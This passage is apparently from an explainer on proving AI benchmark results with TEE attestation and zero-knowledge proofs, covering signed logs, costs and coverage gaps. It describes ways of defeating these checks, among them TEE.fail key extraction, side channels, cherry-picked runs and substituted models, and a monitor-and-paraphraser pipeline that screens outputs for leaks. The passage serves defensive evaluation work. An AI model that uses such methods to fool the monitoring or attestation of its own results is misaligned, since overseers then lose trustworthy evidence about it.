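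The final statement should also give the totals, with 90 questions answered locally and ten forwarded. The measured program writes and signs the log entries, so the tester can't edit them before publication without detection, as they could with an ordinary log. A reader still has to inspect the program's source code, because a program that labels every answer "Alder-8B" would sign false labels for the ten forwarded questions. For those questions, the signature shows only what text the wrapper received, since Cedar-L ran outside the TEE.

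A simpler solution is to remove the fallback and block the server's internet access. If a run then crashes on a question, that question has no answer, and the evaluator can record it as a failure. This also leaves readers with less code to check.

Duddu and He's system shows how to sign the branches when the design includes a second model. The main model answers a question, a monitor checks the answer for private information, and a paraphraser rewrites the answer if the monitor finds any. The monitor and paraphraser both use Qwen3-8B, so Qwen3-8B writes the final wording of a rewritten answer instead of the main model.

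The system signs each step separately. One signature covers the main model, its input and its answer, another covers the monitor's verdict, and a third covers any rewrite. The released text matches the hash in the first signature if the answer was unchanged and the hash in the third if it was rewritten, so a tester could count the rewritten answers and score them separately.

A single signature for the whole system wouldn't show which answers Qwen3-8B had rewritten, and the rewriting could affect the score. With Ministral-8B as the main model, after training to resist leaks, the average score for overlap with the reference answers rose from 0.563 to 0.624 when the monitor and paraphraser were added. The results varied so much between the five runs that the rise could be chance.

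### Proving a calculation without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. It relies on mathematics instead of a chip maker's key.

Imagine a tiny model with two secret weights, w = 14 and b = −3, which computes y = w × x + b. The developer has published a hash of the weights. A user sends x = 6, for the baker's six boxes, and gets y = 81. The proof system turns the calculation into three conditions:

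- t = w × x
- y = t + b
- the hash of w and b equals the published hash

The developer's software then produces a proof that it knows values of w, b and t that meet all three conditions when x is 6 and y is 81. The user can check the proof without seeing those values. If the developer had used different weights, the third condition would fail. (Two answers would reveal the weights of a model this small, but that is because the model is so simple.)

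A real model needs conditions for all of its arithmetic, so the work grows with its size. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied the method to benchmark scores. A zkSNARK is a kind of zero-knowledge proof that is short and doesn't require the two sides to exchange messages. Their system works in two steps:

1. The developer runs the benchmark and proves that weights with a certain hash produced the outputs behind the score.
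2. When a user later receives an answer from the service, the developer proves that weights with the same hash produced that answer.

If the developer proved only the benchmark score, it could test a strong model and serve users a cheaper one. Proving only which weights answered a user would leave that user without a proven score for those weights.

The service can send an answer at once and prove it later, which South and colleagues call "predict, then prove". Or it can prove only the answers that users challenge. If a cheaper model supplies a random 10% of answers, 29 random challenges have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The service can't prove that the committed weights produced that answer, unless both models give the same one.

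The developer also has to choose how much to reveal. If it publishes a proof for every test answer, readers can calculate other statistics, such as the error rate for each group of people in a face-recognition test. But a competitor could train a copy of the model on the outputs. To keep the outputs private, the developer can prove only the final accuracy, but this takes more computation and requires someone to check the grading calculation.

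### The cost of proofs

Each token a language model generates needs its own proof. If replies to the 1,319 GSM8K problems averaged 300 tokens, the benchmark would need almost 400,000 proofs. Computers can produce these in parallel, because the model can finish its reply before the proving starts.

South and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 on small language models, including nanoGPT, a compact program for building models like GPT-2. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the proofs for the full test set took up less than 100 MB. Laminator cites an older result for training a simple statistical model, in which a single pass over 262,144 records took 72 seconds, including the proof.

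Cryptographic proofs remain difficult for larger language models. In April 2026, Bicakci judged them impractical for routine grant assessment with models of tens of billions of parameters. Imamura reached a similar conclusion about software builds and AI audits on GPUs, because the overhead of a proof grows with the complexity of the calculation. A TEE runs nearly the same software as usual, and its overhead is a roughly constant factor.

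Duddu and He cite times of about five to eight minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, but these are for cryptographic methods that keep a user's input secret from the server, not for generating proofs.

### What falls outside the signature or proof

| Design | What it covers | What it leaves out or covers only conditionally |
|---|---|---|
| Duddu and colleagues, accuracy test | Weights, test data, grading code and accuracy | Whether the test data are suitable; the tested classifiers have no chat template or token sampling |
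| Schnabl and colleagues | Server, weights, test data, audit code and total score | Tokenizer, template and sampling settings, unless the hashed files contain them; individual replies |
| Imamura | Weights, auditing program, its configuration and the score | Tokenizer, template, sampling and test data, unless the program or configuration fixes them |
| Bicakci | Runtime, weights, scoring instructions, prompt template, full prompt and output | Document clean-up and the human panel's decision; the tokenizer and sampling settings have no hashes of their own |
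| Duddu and He | Weights, adapter, system prompt, input, output, monitor's verdict and any rewrite | Benchmark grading and the choice of test questions |
| South and colleagues | The network's arithmetic, hash of the weights, inputs and outputs | Tokenizer, template, sampling and complex grading, unless someone adds them to the proof |

A score can be wrong even when its proof is valid, if the proof doesn't cover every step. Suppose the proof for Alder-8B starts from token IDs, and the software that prepares them adds a second start token, as Ollama did. The proof would correctly show how the model responded to the faulty prompt. To find the fault, a reader would have to compare the token IDs with the developer's own.

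Sampling also lets a developer inflate a score with valid proofs. At a temperature above zero, the developer could generate ten replies to each question and prove only the best one. To prevent this, the developer could commit to a random seed before seeing the questions and include the token choice in the proof. South and colleagues had a related problem with an image generator that contains a random step. They left that step out and proved only the part that turns that step's output into an image.

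A proof for one fixed network can't cover answers from a fallback model, because Cedar-L's answers wouldn't meet the conditions for Alder-8B's weights. But the developer could still leave out the ten questions that crashed and prove 63 correct answers out of 90. To prevent this, the claim has to include the full list of questions, fixed in advance.

The developer might also run many attested tests and publish only the favourable ones, as Imamura warns. Customers can specify the test they require. An auditor can go further by publishing one nonce for each planned run, so that readers can see if a result is missing.

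Even complete coverage wouldn't establish validity, because a model that had memorised the answers would also get a valid proof.

### Trust in the hardware

A chip maker, or anyone who obtains a chip's signing key, can produce a false attestation. Imamura cites TEE.fail, a 2026 study that extracted such keys by tapping the connection between processor and memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000, but the attacker needed physical access to the machine. A developer who runs an attested benchmark on its own computers has that access and a reason to cheat. Imamura therefore recommends a neutral host, such as a cloud company with no stake in the result.

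Attackers can also use side channels, which are indirect signs of what a protected program is doing, such as its timing or power use. For example, a longer reply takes longer to generate, so an observer can estimate its length without reading it. Duddu and He prevent this by making the model generate the same number of tokens every time. If a side channel exposes the test questions, the auditor may have to replace them, but the signed score can still be correct. Scores can no longer be trusted if a side channel exposes the key used to sign them.

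When someone finds a flaw, the chip maker can issue a fix and withdraw its approval of the old version. Under Imamura's design, results signed by the old version then fail the check, and the developer has to run the audit again. A developer can also repeat an audit on different companies' hardware so that readers can choose which to trust, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that a flaw in any one of those systems could expose the weights or the questions.

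Someone also has to maintain the manifest. If the grant agency maintains its own manifest, it could approve a different model and then truthfully attest that it had used the approved one. Bicakci suggests a public, time-stamped manifest and would prefer an independent body to keep it.

### When the extra assurance is worth the cost

For a public checkpoint and a public test, repeating the run is usually a better choice than attestation. It needs no special hardware, and using a different runtime can reveal faults that an attestation would not detect. Attestation is more useful when outsiders can't repeat the test because the weights or questions are private.

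The ARC Prize Foundation refused to hand over its private questions for a test of Claude Fable 5. An attested evaluation could in principle have hidden the questions from Anthropic and the model's weights from the foundation. However, a model of that kind may need many GPUs, and Schnabl and colleagues reported in 2025 that the H100's protected mode didn't support more than one.

Where a protected GPU is available, the measured overhead of using it is small, so most of the work is likely to be in preparing and checking the software. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trust in the chip maker, but they currently suit small models and occasional challenges better than full benchmarks of large language models.

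Google, Microsoft and Amazon already rent out machines with TEEs. According to Bicakci, a Microsoft Azure service runs language models in a TEE and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, runtime and system prompt. Schnabl and colleagues compare the openness of their design to that of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, whose software outsiders can inspect. These services mainly protect users' data. The systems described here for attesting benchmark scores are still research prototypes and proposals, although South and colleagues' proof software is publicly available.
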